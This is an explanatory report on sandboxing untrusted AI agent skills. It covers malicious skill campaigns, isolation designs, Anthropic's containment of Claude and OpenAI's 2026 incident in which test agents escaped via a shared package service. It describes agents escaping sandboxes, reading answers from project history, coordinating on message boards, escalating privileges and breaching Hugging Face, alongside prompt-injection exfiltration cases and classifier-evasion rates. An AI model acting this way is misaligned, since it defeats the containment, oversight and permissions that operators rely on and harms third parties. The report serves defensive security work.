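# Running untrusted agent skills and tool code in sandboxes: containment, evidence and audit

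## Agent skills, sandboxes and what a test run can show

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or a file editor, over many steps. A skill is a folder of written instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads to gain an ability, such as filling in PDF forms or following share prices. Anyone can write a skill, and public marketplaces now offer tens of thousands of them, most by authors the user has never heard of. People who run agents therefore want to run code that they have no particular reason to trust, and they would like to know beforehand what it does. For both purposes they mostly use a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside it can reach.

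### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, devised the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires a single file, SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, followed by the author's free-text instructions to the agent for doing the task. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

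An agent loads a skill in three stages, which saves room in the model's context (the text it has before it at any moment). At startup, the agent reads only the names and descriptions of the installed skills, about 100 tokens, or word fragments, each. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the rest of that SKILL.md. It reads other files only when the instructions lead to them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a PDF skill in which Claude opens the main file with a shell command, reads a second file about forms, and can then run a bundled Python script that lists a document's form fields. Claude can run the script without reading it, which is efficient but means the model may never check the code for anything suspicious.

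The script also normally runs with the agent's permissions, because the agent starts it from the shell it uses for its own commands and an operating system normally gives a new program the permissions of the program that started it. If the agent can read a folder of passwords, so can the script. The skill's written instructions carry the same authority, since the agent acts on them with its own logins. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their email, calendars and chats. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that its skills ran in the operator's own process context without a sandbox, and that the installer did not check signatures. The *Skills* page of OpenClaw's manual now tells users to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code" and to prefer sandboxed runs for risky tools.

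What a skill can do depends on more than the contents of its folder, so the same folder can be harmless on one machine and dangerous on another. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the folder's contents, the policy of the machine that hosts the agent, and an actual run with its effects.

### Marketplaces and the ClawHavoc campaign

Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, in March 2026, 65,175 in June and 68,096 by mid-July. Few people look at them closely, judging by the 77.86% of June listings that had neither a star nor a comment. The researchers found wording or code that pointed to at least one sensitive ability in 85.06% of the skills whose text they could read, with shell commands in 58% and network access in 57%. These matches are evidence only about the text, and many useful skills need a shell.

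At the start of February 2026, Koi, a security company, published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. It found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, and had professional-looking documentation. Under "prerequisites", the documentation listed an extra program to install first. On Apple computers, this was Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys. The malware was on outside servers that the instructions led to, not in the skill's folder.

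According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the campaign's operators needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub. The same paper reports that the security team Antiy CERT had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, one of which had published 677. Koi's total was 824 on 16 February, when the marketplace had passed 10,700 skills, so the two teams evidently counted differently.

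ClawHub responded by adding automated screening, which helped but did not catch everything. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that the marketplace had not blocked between February and May 2026. OpenClaw deleted them after the report. Two delivered password stealers, as in ClawHavoc. Another contained no conventional malware. It gave financial advice and instructed the agent to fetch its product list from the publisher's server and always use the referral links in it, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time after installation.

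### What a mismatch proves

Another way to check a skill is to compare what it is supposed to do with what its files would have it do. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* reports such a comparison for 49,943 OpenClaw skills, and Wu, Li and Liu (2026) give the full method in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*. They listed 29 capabilities, such as reading sensitive files, sending data over the network or running shell commands. For each skill, they used automatic code analysis and a language model to build two sets of capabilities, without running the skill. The declared set D contains the capabilities mentioned in the skill's metadata and descriptions, and the actual set A contains those that appear in its code and instructions.

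A mismatch is any capability in one set but not the other. The operational worry is an undeclared capability, which is in A but not in D, such as code that sends data out when the description doesn't mention it. A capability in D but not in A is often left over from a copied template. Wu and colleagues found 250,706 mismatches, of which 135,187, a little over half, were undeclared capabilities. They found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of skills, counting only the mismatches that they sorted into one of 137 groups. Including the unsorted mismatches raises the figure to 91.0%.

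This figure shows that descriptions on this marketplace are a poor guide to what the skills can do, but not that four in five skills are dangerous. Wu and colleagues used fixed rules and a language model to classify 163,754 of the mismatches by probable cause, and attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. They also predicted that 5.0% of the skills carried a multi-step attack, such as reading a secret and then sending it away. Two people checked a sample of 150 mismatches by hand, but they did not check the intent labels. In the 122 cases where both reached a definite answer, the evidence supported between 87.7% and 97.5% of the claimed capabilities. The analysis also records that a skill sends data over the network but not where the data goes, so it can't distinguish a weather skill's call to its own weather service from a call to any other server. A skill whose description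 matches its capabilities can still be malicious, since a skill that steals credentials would match if it openly declared access to credentials and the network.

Other estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary widely. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills by their behaviour in a snapshot of 98,380, or 0.16%. Snyk (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, about 1.9%. Koi's February total is nearly 8% of ClawHub, and the classifier of Wu and colleagues gives 8.8%. Some of the spread must come from differences in marketplace and month, since ClawHavoc had just flooded ClawHub, and some comes from different standards of proof. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that marketplaces' own scans flag 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory,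 but acknowledges that many of these may be false alarms.

Even the confirmed cases may be wrong. Wu and colleagues, collecting known malicious skills for a benchmark, could still retrieve 56 of the 157 on the list. They discarded twelve of these as possibly mislabelled because neither a test run nor a reading of the files showed malicious behaviour.

### Three sources of harm

An agent can do damage because of text it reads while working, even if the author of its skill or tool isn't malicious. A web page, an email or a project's documentation may contain instructions addressed to the agent, and the agent may follow them as if its user had written them. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a GitHub connector, which can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned document into the model's context.

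An agent can also overstep its limits without an attacker. Anthropic reports that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Loose wording in a skill may make such behavior more likely. Skill authors write limits in ordinary language, and *No Attack Required* (2026) points out that different agents, or different runs of one agent, may interpret the same limit differently.

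Checking skills before installation mainly addresses malicious authors, who put something harmful in the skill or at an address it leads to. With an injected instruction, the skill itself may be clean because the instruction arrives later. When an agent oversteps, there may be no bad text to find. Anthropic also lists users who ask for something harmful, through malice or carelessness, as a source of harm. Limits on what the agent can reach apply whatever the cause, which is the main argument for confinement.

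### Forms of isolation

The forms of isolation differ in how much the confined code shares with the host, the machine it runs on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to have the kernel open files, start processes or send data.

A process sandbox, the lightest form, runs the code as an ordinary program on the host and uses rules to limit which of its requests succeed. According to the documentation for gVisor, an open-source sandbox, these schemes typically rely on hooks inside the host's kernel. The code shares that kernel with the host and can access any files the rules leave open.

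A container gives a set of processes its own view of files, other processes and the network. Those processes still use the host's kernel and make system calls to it directly, as Edera, a vendor of isolation software, explains. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let the code escape. The ranking is rough here, since a strict process sandbox may well contain code better than a carelessly configured container.

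A user-space kernel acts as a substitute kernel between the confined code and the host's real one. In gVisor, this substitute is a program called the Sentry, which runs on the host like any other application. gVisor intercepts each system call from the confined code and handles it inside the Sentry, which makes only limited calls of its own to the host's kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* describes a second line of defence that restricts which system calls the Sentry itself can make. To break out, the confined code must first subvert the Sentry and then find a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach.

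A virtual machine is a simulated computer with a complete kernel of its own. It shares the physical hardware with the host and depends on the hypervisor, the software that keeps the two apart. This is usually the strongest of the four, and gVisor's overview grants that it can isolate very well, at the price of more memory and a slower start. (gVisor competes with virtual machines, so its view of the costs is an interested one.)

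All of these protect the host from code that tries to break out of the sandbox, but they do not protect data that the operator has put inside it. If a virtual machine has the user's whole home folder attached and an open internet connection, a script inside it can send every document in that folder to an outside server. Sandboxes therefore need three further measures. File limits expose only the folders a task needs, read-only if possible. Egress control restricts which outside addresses and services the code may contact, usually through an allowlist, which blocks everything not on it. The third measure is to keep credentials, such as passwords and access keys, outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be stolen from it, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker. OpenClaw's settings follow this measure in part, since the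 keys that a user registers for a skill go to the host process for that turn and not into the sandbox.

The security engineer Ashley Kingscote (2026) counts seven layers in *Sandboxing and AI*: the four already described (walls, files, network and data), plus limits on computing resources, control over individual actions, and monitoring.

### Confining and observing

Operators use sandboxes to prevent skills from doing harm, but examiners can also use them to monitor what a suspect skill does. The examiner wants the skill to carry out its malicious behavior where it can do no harm and the behavior can be recorded. Security practitioners call such a test run detonation. It is useful because a static scanner, which judges a skill by reading its files, can miss a payload that the author has disguised. But the two uses conflict, because the measures that make a sandbox safe also remove the conditions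 under which a malicious skill acts.

ClawHavoc's malware, for example, sat on outside servers. In a sandbox without a network, the examiner would record an attempt to connect but no theft. With the network open, the theft could go ahead, but the live malware could also communicate with its operators. Credentials raise the same difficulty, because a skill that steals keys does nothing unusual in a sandbox without keys. It may not even start, since OpenClaw loads a skill only if the programs and keys it lists as requirements are present. A test in a bare environment can therefore produce a clean record because the skill never ran. Examiners can supply decoys, such as false keys and invented documents, but these have to be realistic enough to trigger the theft. Anthropic also advises trying unfamiliar remote tools on fake data first.

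Strong isolation can also make a skill harder to examine. After companies found that their security software could not look inside a virtual machine, Anthropic wrote that "isolation reduces visibility". gVisor has a similar problem. Its Sentry answers the code's system calls itself, so a monitor that watches only the host's kernel records the Sentry's few requests and misses most of the skill's. Monitoring tools therefore have to run inside the sandbox, or the sandbox has to export its own records.

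A test run is also limited by its coverage, the share of a skill's possible behaviours that it triggers. Koi found two betting-market skills that worked as advertised but had a backdoor in the ordinary search function. Installing them would not have revealed it, because the backdoor ran only when somebody searched for a market. The financial adviser with the referral links is even harder to test, because its publisher could serve one list during the test and another the week after. If a skill steals a decoy key during a run, that is strong evidence against it, but a clean run is evidence only about the paths the agent took, with that configuration, on that day.

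### Where the evidence lies

A run leaves traces in several places, and no single one is enough. For example, Koi also found a supposed weather tool that read the agent's configuration file, which can hold access keys, and sent the contents to an outside web address. Suppose an examiner runs this tool in a sandbox and records everything.

The agent's own messages would probably contain a weather report. The agent might not be hiding anything, since it need not have read the script. The tool calls, which record the agent's requests to its tools and the results, would show that it ran a weather script and got some text back, but not what the script did while running. The system calls would show the script opening the configuration file and then a network connection, among many harmless requests. Comparing the files before and after would reveal nothing, because reading a file leaves its contents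 unchanged, though it would readily expose a skill that installs a program or alters a startup setting. The network traffic would show the destination, the time and the amount of data, but encryption would hide the contents unless the examiner had arranged to decrypt them.

To show theft, the examiner has to link the step that read the key to the step that sent it. System calls alone may not show this link, because an agent can read a secret with one tool and type it into another, and in between the secret exists only as text in the model's context. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses taint tracking, which follows marked data from where a program reads it to where the program writes or sends it.

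To learn what the agent did, examiners study its trajectory, the ordered sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results in one run, usually by reading a transcript, the saved text of that trajectory. A transcript can look entirely normal after an attack. Anthropic notes that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into sending data away, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call", a permitted request to an outside service. A script with the agent's privileges can also change or delete any log that the agent could, so records that the sandbox writes somewhere the agent can't reach are stronger evidence than those it keeps inside.

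## How Anthropic confines Claude in three products

Claude runs code in three of Anthropic's products, and each has a different kind of sandbox. Claude.ai, the chat service, uses a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, an agent for programmers, runs on the user's machine and can use a process sandbox. Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer at launch. In May 2026 Anthropic described all three designs and several failures that its staff or outside researchers had found in them.

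Anthropic first considers how likely an agent is to do something harmful and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage, or "blast radius", grows as agents get more access. A company can limit the damage by having a person approve the agent's actions or by restricting what the agent can reach. Anthropic began with approvals in Claude Code and has since put most of its effort into restrictions.

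### A temporary container for claude.ai

Claude.ai runs code in a container whose file system lasts for only one session. The code can't access the user's computer, so the user has no permission requests to review. Code that escaped the container would threaten Anthropic's servers and other customers' sessions, and Anthropic therefore treats the product largely as a conventional server security problem. The design also limits what Claude can do, because it has no lasting workspace and can't work directly on files on the user's computer.

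Before the launch, Anthropic's reviewers concentrated on what the company had built itself, such as network settings and the logins between internal services. Unlike gVisor, these parts had not withstood years of attack by well-equipped adversaries. Anthropic's general lesson is that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself", and most of the failures it admits were in parts it had built.

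### Approvals and a sandbox for Claude Code

Claude Code has access to files, a shell and a network because a programming agent is of little use without them. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic thought users could judge these requests because most users are developers who can read a shell command. Within weeks, though, Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue, in which people give each request less attention as they get more of them. Users approved about 93% of the requests.

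Anthropic then added a sandbox that users have to switch on. It is built from operating system features, Seatbelt on Apple computers and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside it normally run without a permission prompt, but they can write only in the project folder and contact only approved addresses. A proxy, a program that relays network traffic, runs outside the sandbox and enforces the list of addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the network limit depends on the file limit, because without the file limit a hijacked agent could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

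In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures the drop in interruptions and doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented. The argument for the sandbox is that users who seldom see prompts may read them, and that the limits hold even if they don't read them.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the manual page for the feature, describes gaps in these limits. By default, commands can read the whole computer except for certain denied folders. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow the permission rules. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it again outside the sandbox. The user also decides whether to allow a new address. People therefore still make the riskiest decisions, unless an administrator has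 turned these exceptions off. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox.

Even with the sandbox running and no exceptions, a hijacked command could destroy files in the project folder. It could also send any data it can read to an approved address that accepts it.

Claude Code also failed before any of these limits applied. When a developer opens a project folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. But it used to read the project's settings first, and those settings can name commands to run automatically. A stranger's project could therefore run code on the machine of a developer who had only opened it for review. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws of this general type. It fixed each by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before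 reading or acting on the project's settings.

Project files can also cause problems after the user has trusted the project. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported that in four other coding tools, trusted programs outside the sandbox could act on files that the agent had written inside it. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, the vendors fixed most of the flaws, but Google rated its two as hard to exploit and did not patch them.

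### How well people and classifiers judge requests

An approval rate of 93% doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve those too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence. It reports an approval rate of 97%, but users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what they see. It also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the company running the study replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect from approval fatigue.

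The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers at work may well catch more of the dangerous commands. But even if they caught them at three times the testers' rate, they would still approve more than half.

Anthropic's alternative, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is auto mode, in which a model called a classifier decides in the user's place whether to block an action. Claude Code allows low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, without this check. For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents Claude from persuading the classifier to allow an action, and keeps text that an attacker has planted in a web page from reaching the classifier. The classifier first runs a quick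 check that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons more slowly about whatever that check flags. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code involves the user again.

According to the May account, auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using a password it happened to find. The figure is based on only 52 real cases, of which auto mode's classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as the user's consent. The classifier mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

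Later results are better. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment, and let through only six that a tester had refused. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks to fool the classifier, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans. These tests compare the classifier with typical users or with no check at all. Anthropic concedes that someone who now reviews every action carefully might be worse off with auto mode, and still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

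An attacker can also keep trying to get past a classifier. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Anthropic therefore wants hard limits that apply to whatever the classifier misses.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt included routine setup steps, along with instructions to read a file of cloud login keys and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repeat runs, Claude completed the theft 24 times.

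Every run used the same prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how often such attacks work in general. But the model's own safeguards were almost no help against this one. Anthropic convincingly explains that those safeguards compare what Claude does with what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. A network limit would have blocked the transfer regardless of intent, and a file limit could have kept the keys out of reach. In Claude Code's sandbox, the network limit might have been the only protection, because commands can read much of the computer by default. Anthropic has since designed the classifier never to approve sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. That might stop a prompt like this, but a model still has to recognise that the data is secret and that the service is an outside one.

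### Cowork's virtual machine

Most Cowork users can't read shell commands, so there is little point in asking them to approve one. Anthropic therefore gave the first version a boundary that did not depend on user approval. Code ran in a virtual machine and was supposed to have access only to Claude's settings folder and the user's chosen working folder, which Cowork can attach as read-only or as writable without deletion. The user's passwords stayed outside the virtual machine, in the computer's own password store. The virtual machine received only a session token, a temporary credential with reduced powers that can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own login. Claude could still damage or leak the working folder's contents, or misuse any outside service the user had connected.

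At first the agent loop, the program that passes the conversation to the model and has the tools carry out the model's next step, also ran inside the virtual machine. This meant that no program outside could grant an exception to the confinement. Claude Code does have an outside program that decides whether to sandbox each command, and an injected prompt or a tired user can lead it to the wrong decision.

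If the virtual machine failed to start, however, the user had no agent. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host, where Claude can keep answering and help find the fault. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that file and web tools now keep working during such a failure, while shell commands return a message that the workspace is unavailable. So Cowork does not run commands without its sandbox, unlike Claude Code with its default settings.

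Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. These programs run on the user's computer and connect Claude to other software through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to the machine caused problems with other software they relied on. Some could not run inside it at all because they had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

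Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal impact on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. This is true of the code, but Claude's own file operations and web requests no longer pass through the virtual machine. A permission system in Cowork's software checks them against the folders the user has connected and the organisation's network rules. This is a weaker guarantee than a hypervisor's, according to Anthropic's own lesson about self-built layers. Local tool servers weaken containment further, since a malicious one could presumably do anything that other malicious programs on the computer could.

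The boundary around the code was also weaker than Anthropic's May account suggested. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that in July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI got from the virtual machine to files all over the host Mac, and that Anthropic closed their report as "informative" without a direct fix. Standard components fail as well, as The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) shows. Anthropic's statement in May that these components had held in all its products, while its own additions failed, was a fair summary of the incidents it described.

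New Cowork sessions run on Anthropic's servers by default, although existing desktop installations can still run locally. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* presents this as a convenience, since tasks can continue while the user's computer is off. Remote sessions are also isolated differently from local ones. The agent loop and the code share a temporary sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. All outgoing traffic passes through an external proxy that the code can't alter, and logins for connected services stay outside the sandbox. Claude can reach files on the user's computer only through the desktop app, and only in connected folders, but Anthropic's servers process the contents of any local file it opens.

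### What an allowlist entry permits

Cowork's local virtual machine had an allowlist of outside addresses, which had to include Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. Two days after Cowork's launch, the security company PromptArmor showed how data could leave by this route. In the demonstration, a document disguised as a skill in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination address, which was on the list. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had disclosed the underlying weakness in claude.ai before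 Cowork existed.

When a filter checks only addresses, each entry on its allowlist permits everything the server at that address will do, for any account. The server that answers Cowork's requests to Claude, for example, also stores files for any customer with a valid key, and the filter can't allow the first function without the second. Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, but now suggests thinking of each entry as a grant of capabilities. The manual for Claude Code's sandbox similarly warns that allowing a broad address such as GitHub's, where anyone can store code, can let data leave. A shared package service played a similar role when OpenAI's test agents escaped their sandbox in 2026.

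Anthropic fixed the leak with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts requests to the API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token the virtual machine received when the session was set up, so it rejects a key that came in with a document. It also blocks requests that would have the server fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic's servers could not have made the token check, because they cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's program. Only the virtual machine can identify the session's token. The upload function remains on the server, but an upload can no longer go to a stranger's account.

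Such a check requires a proxy that can read the requests. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox does not decrypt traffic and allows or blocks connections by domain name alone, so an organisation that wants a similar check there has to install its own proxy.

Like Anthropic, Vercel has had trouble with a network filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that a flaw in the filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation, could let data out through an approved server. It also reported that Vercel had told the researchers it needed time to find a patch.

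### Monitoring a sealed machine

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their employees' computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. EDR could not inspect the inside of Cowork's virtual machine, which showed up only as a single hypervisor process. This can be a serious obstacle for a company whose compliance rules require it to monitor every machine. The company's EDR can't observe Cowork's cloud sessions either, because they run on Anthropic's servers.

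As a partial substitute, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs in OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data. In May it said that administrators retrieved these logs after the fact, and acknowledged that this was not live monitoring. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* now describes a real-time stream that a company can connect to its alarm systems. This shortens the delay but still doesn't give the company what EDR would. Cowork itself reports the events, which cover prompts, tool calls, approvals and the files that Claude touches. They don't provide an independent view of the processes inside the virtual machine, and exporting an event doesn't stop the action it records.

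The default settings also leave out much of what an investigator would need. Cowork exports no logs until an administrator supplies an address for them. In current versions, the exported events then include each tool's name, whether the call succeeded and how long it took, but not the text of prompts, Claude's answers or tool inputs. Skills that don't come from Anthropic appear only under a placeholder name, so if one turned out to be malicious, the default log would show that somebody had used an outside skill but not which one. Administrators can turn on fuller recording for sessions that start in the desktop app, but they then have to protect logs that may contain confidential material. Sessions that start on the web or on a phone export only the basic data, whatever the setting.

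Anthropic now offers fuller records through its Compliance API, which lets companies retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. An earlier help page, *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, told administrators that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, the API now supplies transcripts of sessions in both products, including the prompts, responses, tool activity and user's identity. Anthropic keeps these transcripts on its own servers, where code on the user's machine cannot reach them. The service is in beta for Enterprise customers and excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through other companies' clouds.

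## How OpenAI's test agents got out of their sandbox in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when hundreds of the agents in the test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The opening they used was similar to the one in Claude Cowork, where files leaked through a server that the network filter had to allow, but the consequences were much larger. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the attack came from agents running on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

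### The intended design

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes a research environment in which each run (one training or testing job) had its own container. Inside it, the agent had a shell, Python and sometimes a browser. OpenAI set the network limits separately from the container and varied their strictness by task. Some runs could get web content through WebCache, a centrally controlled service. The runs in the July test had no direct internet access.

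Even an agent without internet access often has to install packages, the software libraries that programmers normally download from public servers. OpenAI did not want its containers to contact those servers, so it hosted JFrog's package service, Artifactory, inside the research environment. Artifactory had the internet access that the containers lacked, and it fetched packages, kept copies and passed them on. Many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

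In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this a "highly isolated environment" in which agents could use the network only to install packages. That fairly described the containers' rules, but the agents' access also depended on which actions Artifactory would perform for them.

### Why separate containers did not separate the agents

Two separate containers can exchange data through a program that both are allowed to contact. OpenAI's agents could read from and write to Artifactory, so a file that one agent stored there was available to the others, including agents that started after the first had finished.

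The shared login made this worse. The security engineer Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that Artifactory treated all the runs using it as the same user. An agent that gave the login administrator rights would control a service that all the others relied on. Giving each run its own read-only login would have made the agents' first exchanges much harder, but it would not have been enough by itself, since agents later found a way to leave messages without logging in.

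Artifactory was also a confused deputy, a program with wide access that someone with less access can get to act for them. As with Cowork's allowlist, letting the agents contact Artifactory in effect let them use everything it could do, including whatever its flaws made possible.

The shared service can be outside the company, since any website that lets visitors write can connect runs that can reach it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI's agents also left messages for one another on a public German wiki in June. When the wiki's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name at the end of the alphabet.

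### May and June: a message board and two missed signals

The trouble started on 8 May, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to make Artifactory, a service for handing out packages, fetch them. The attempt failed and the network limit held, but in the process the agent stored a file on Artifactory. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day other agents found such notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because Artifactory's permissions were too broad and let everyone who used it store files.

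On 26 May, agents got past the network limit by using a flaw in Artifactory to make it send requests to the internet for them. Information on the message board helped them. The same day, agents in unrelated research misused WebCache, which OpenAI had set up to give runs controlled access to internet content. WebCache also passed on requests that changed things on other people's websites. The agents had found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, and they used the tokens and WebCache to create a repository and a small relay program on Hugging Face's site.

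Around this time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw some of the forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next stage of the incident in July did not know about the board or what it meant.

According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, training of the persistent research model began on 11 June, when both the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings more and more during one of the training runs behind this model, and were rewarded when the probing helped them finish a task. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the model's behaviour in July. If so, the delay in repairing the gap not only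 let some agents out but also helped teach a model to look for gaps.

On 26 June, agents in the cybersecurity test used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared login into an administrator login (privilege escalation). They created accounts that would outlast their own runs, and over the next few days they installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service.

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, a systematic search for programs that accept network connections. Responders traced it to the test and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons. They may have excused the activity because a test of attacking skills is supposed to produce traffic that looks like an attack. The agents had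 held administrator rights for at most a little over a day, and the break-in at Hugging Face was still two weeks away, so this was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent it.

### A repair that lasted two days

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and put it out of service. Responders opened an incident the next day and found the unauthorised administrator account and the add-ons. They took the service offline, saved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July OpenAI built a new Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the parts with the flaw. It also told JFrog about the flaw. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

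The repair held at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July failed. But shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the new service came online, an agent used it to reach a public website. Later that day, agents started a new message board by using messages as folder names in Artifactory, which let them create folders without logging in.

OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the agents still shared a service that they could write to and that could reach the internet, which was what had made the flaw dangerous. Most of those involved seem to have treated the outage as a security breach of one server and responded in the usual way, by revoking credentials and rebuilding. A responder who saw the message board as a containment failure might have asked whether the tests should have such a service at all.

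### The Hugging Face compromise

The test that resumed was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products, and let some agents reason for far longer than those products allow. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

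On 9 July two agents separately broke out of their containers and gained root access (full control) in the virtual machine that hosted them. OpenAI does not report that either agent broke out of the virtual machine itself. When one of them tried to contact the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, because they did not depend on the machine the agent had taken over. The agent then used further flaws in Artifactory, which could still get through those controls.

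The next day an agent found 14 working logins of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents used exposed logins and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to read secrets from its production servers and then run commands on them. Users had contributed to the breach by publishing their own credentials, and Hugging Face by keeping powerful credentials within reach of the servers that processed files from strangers.

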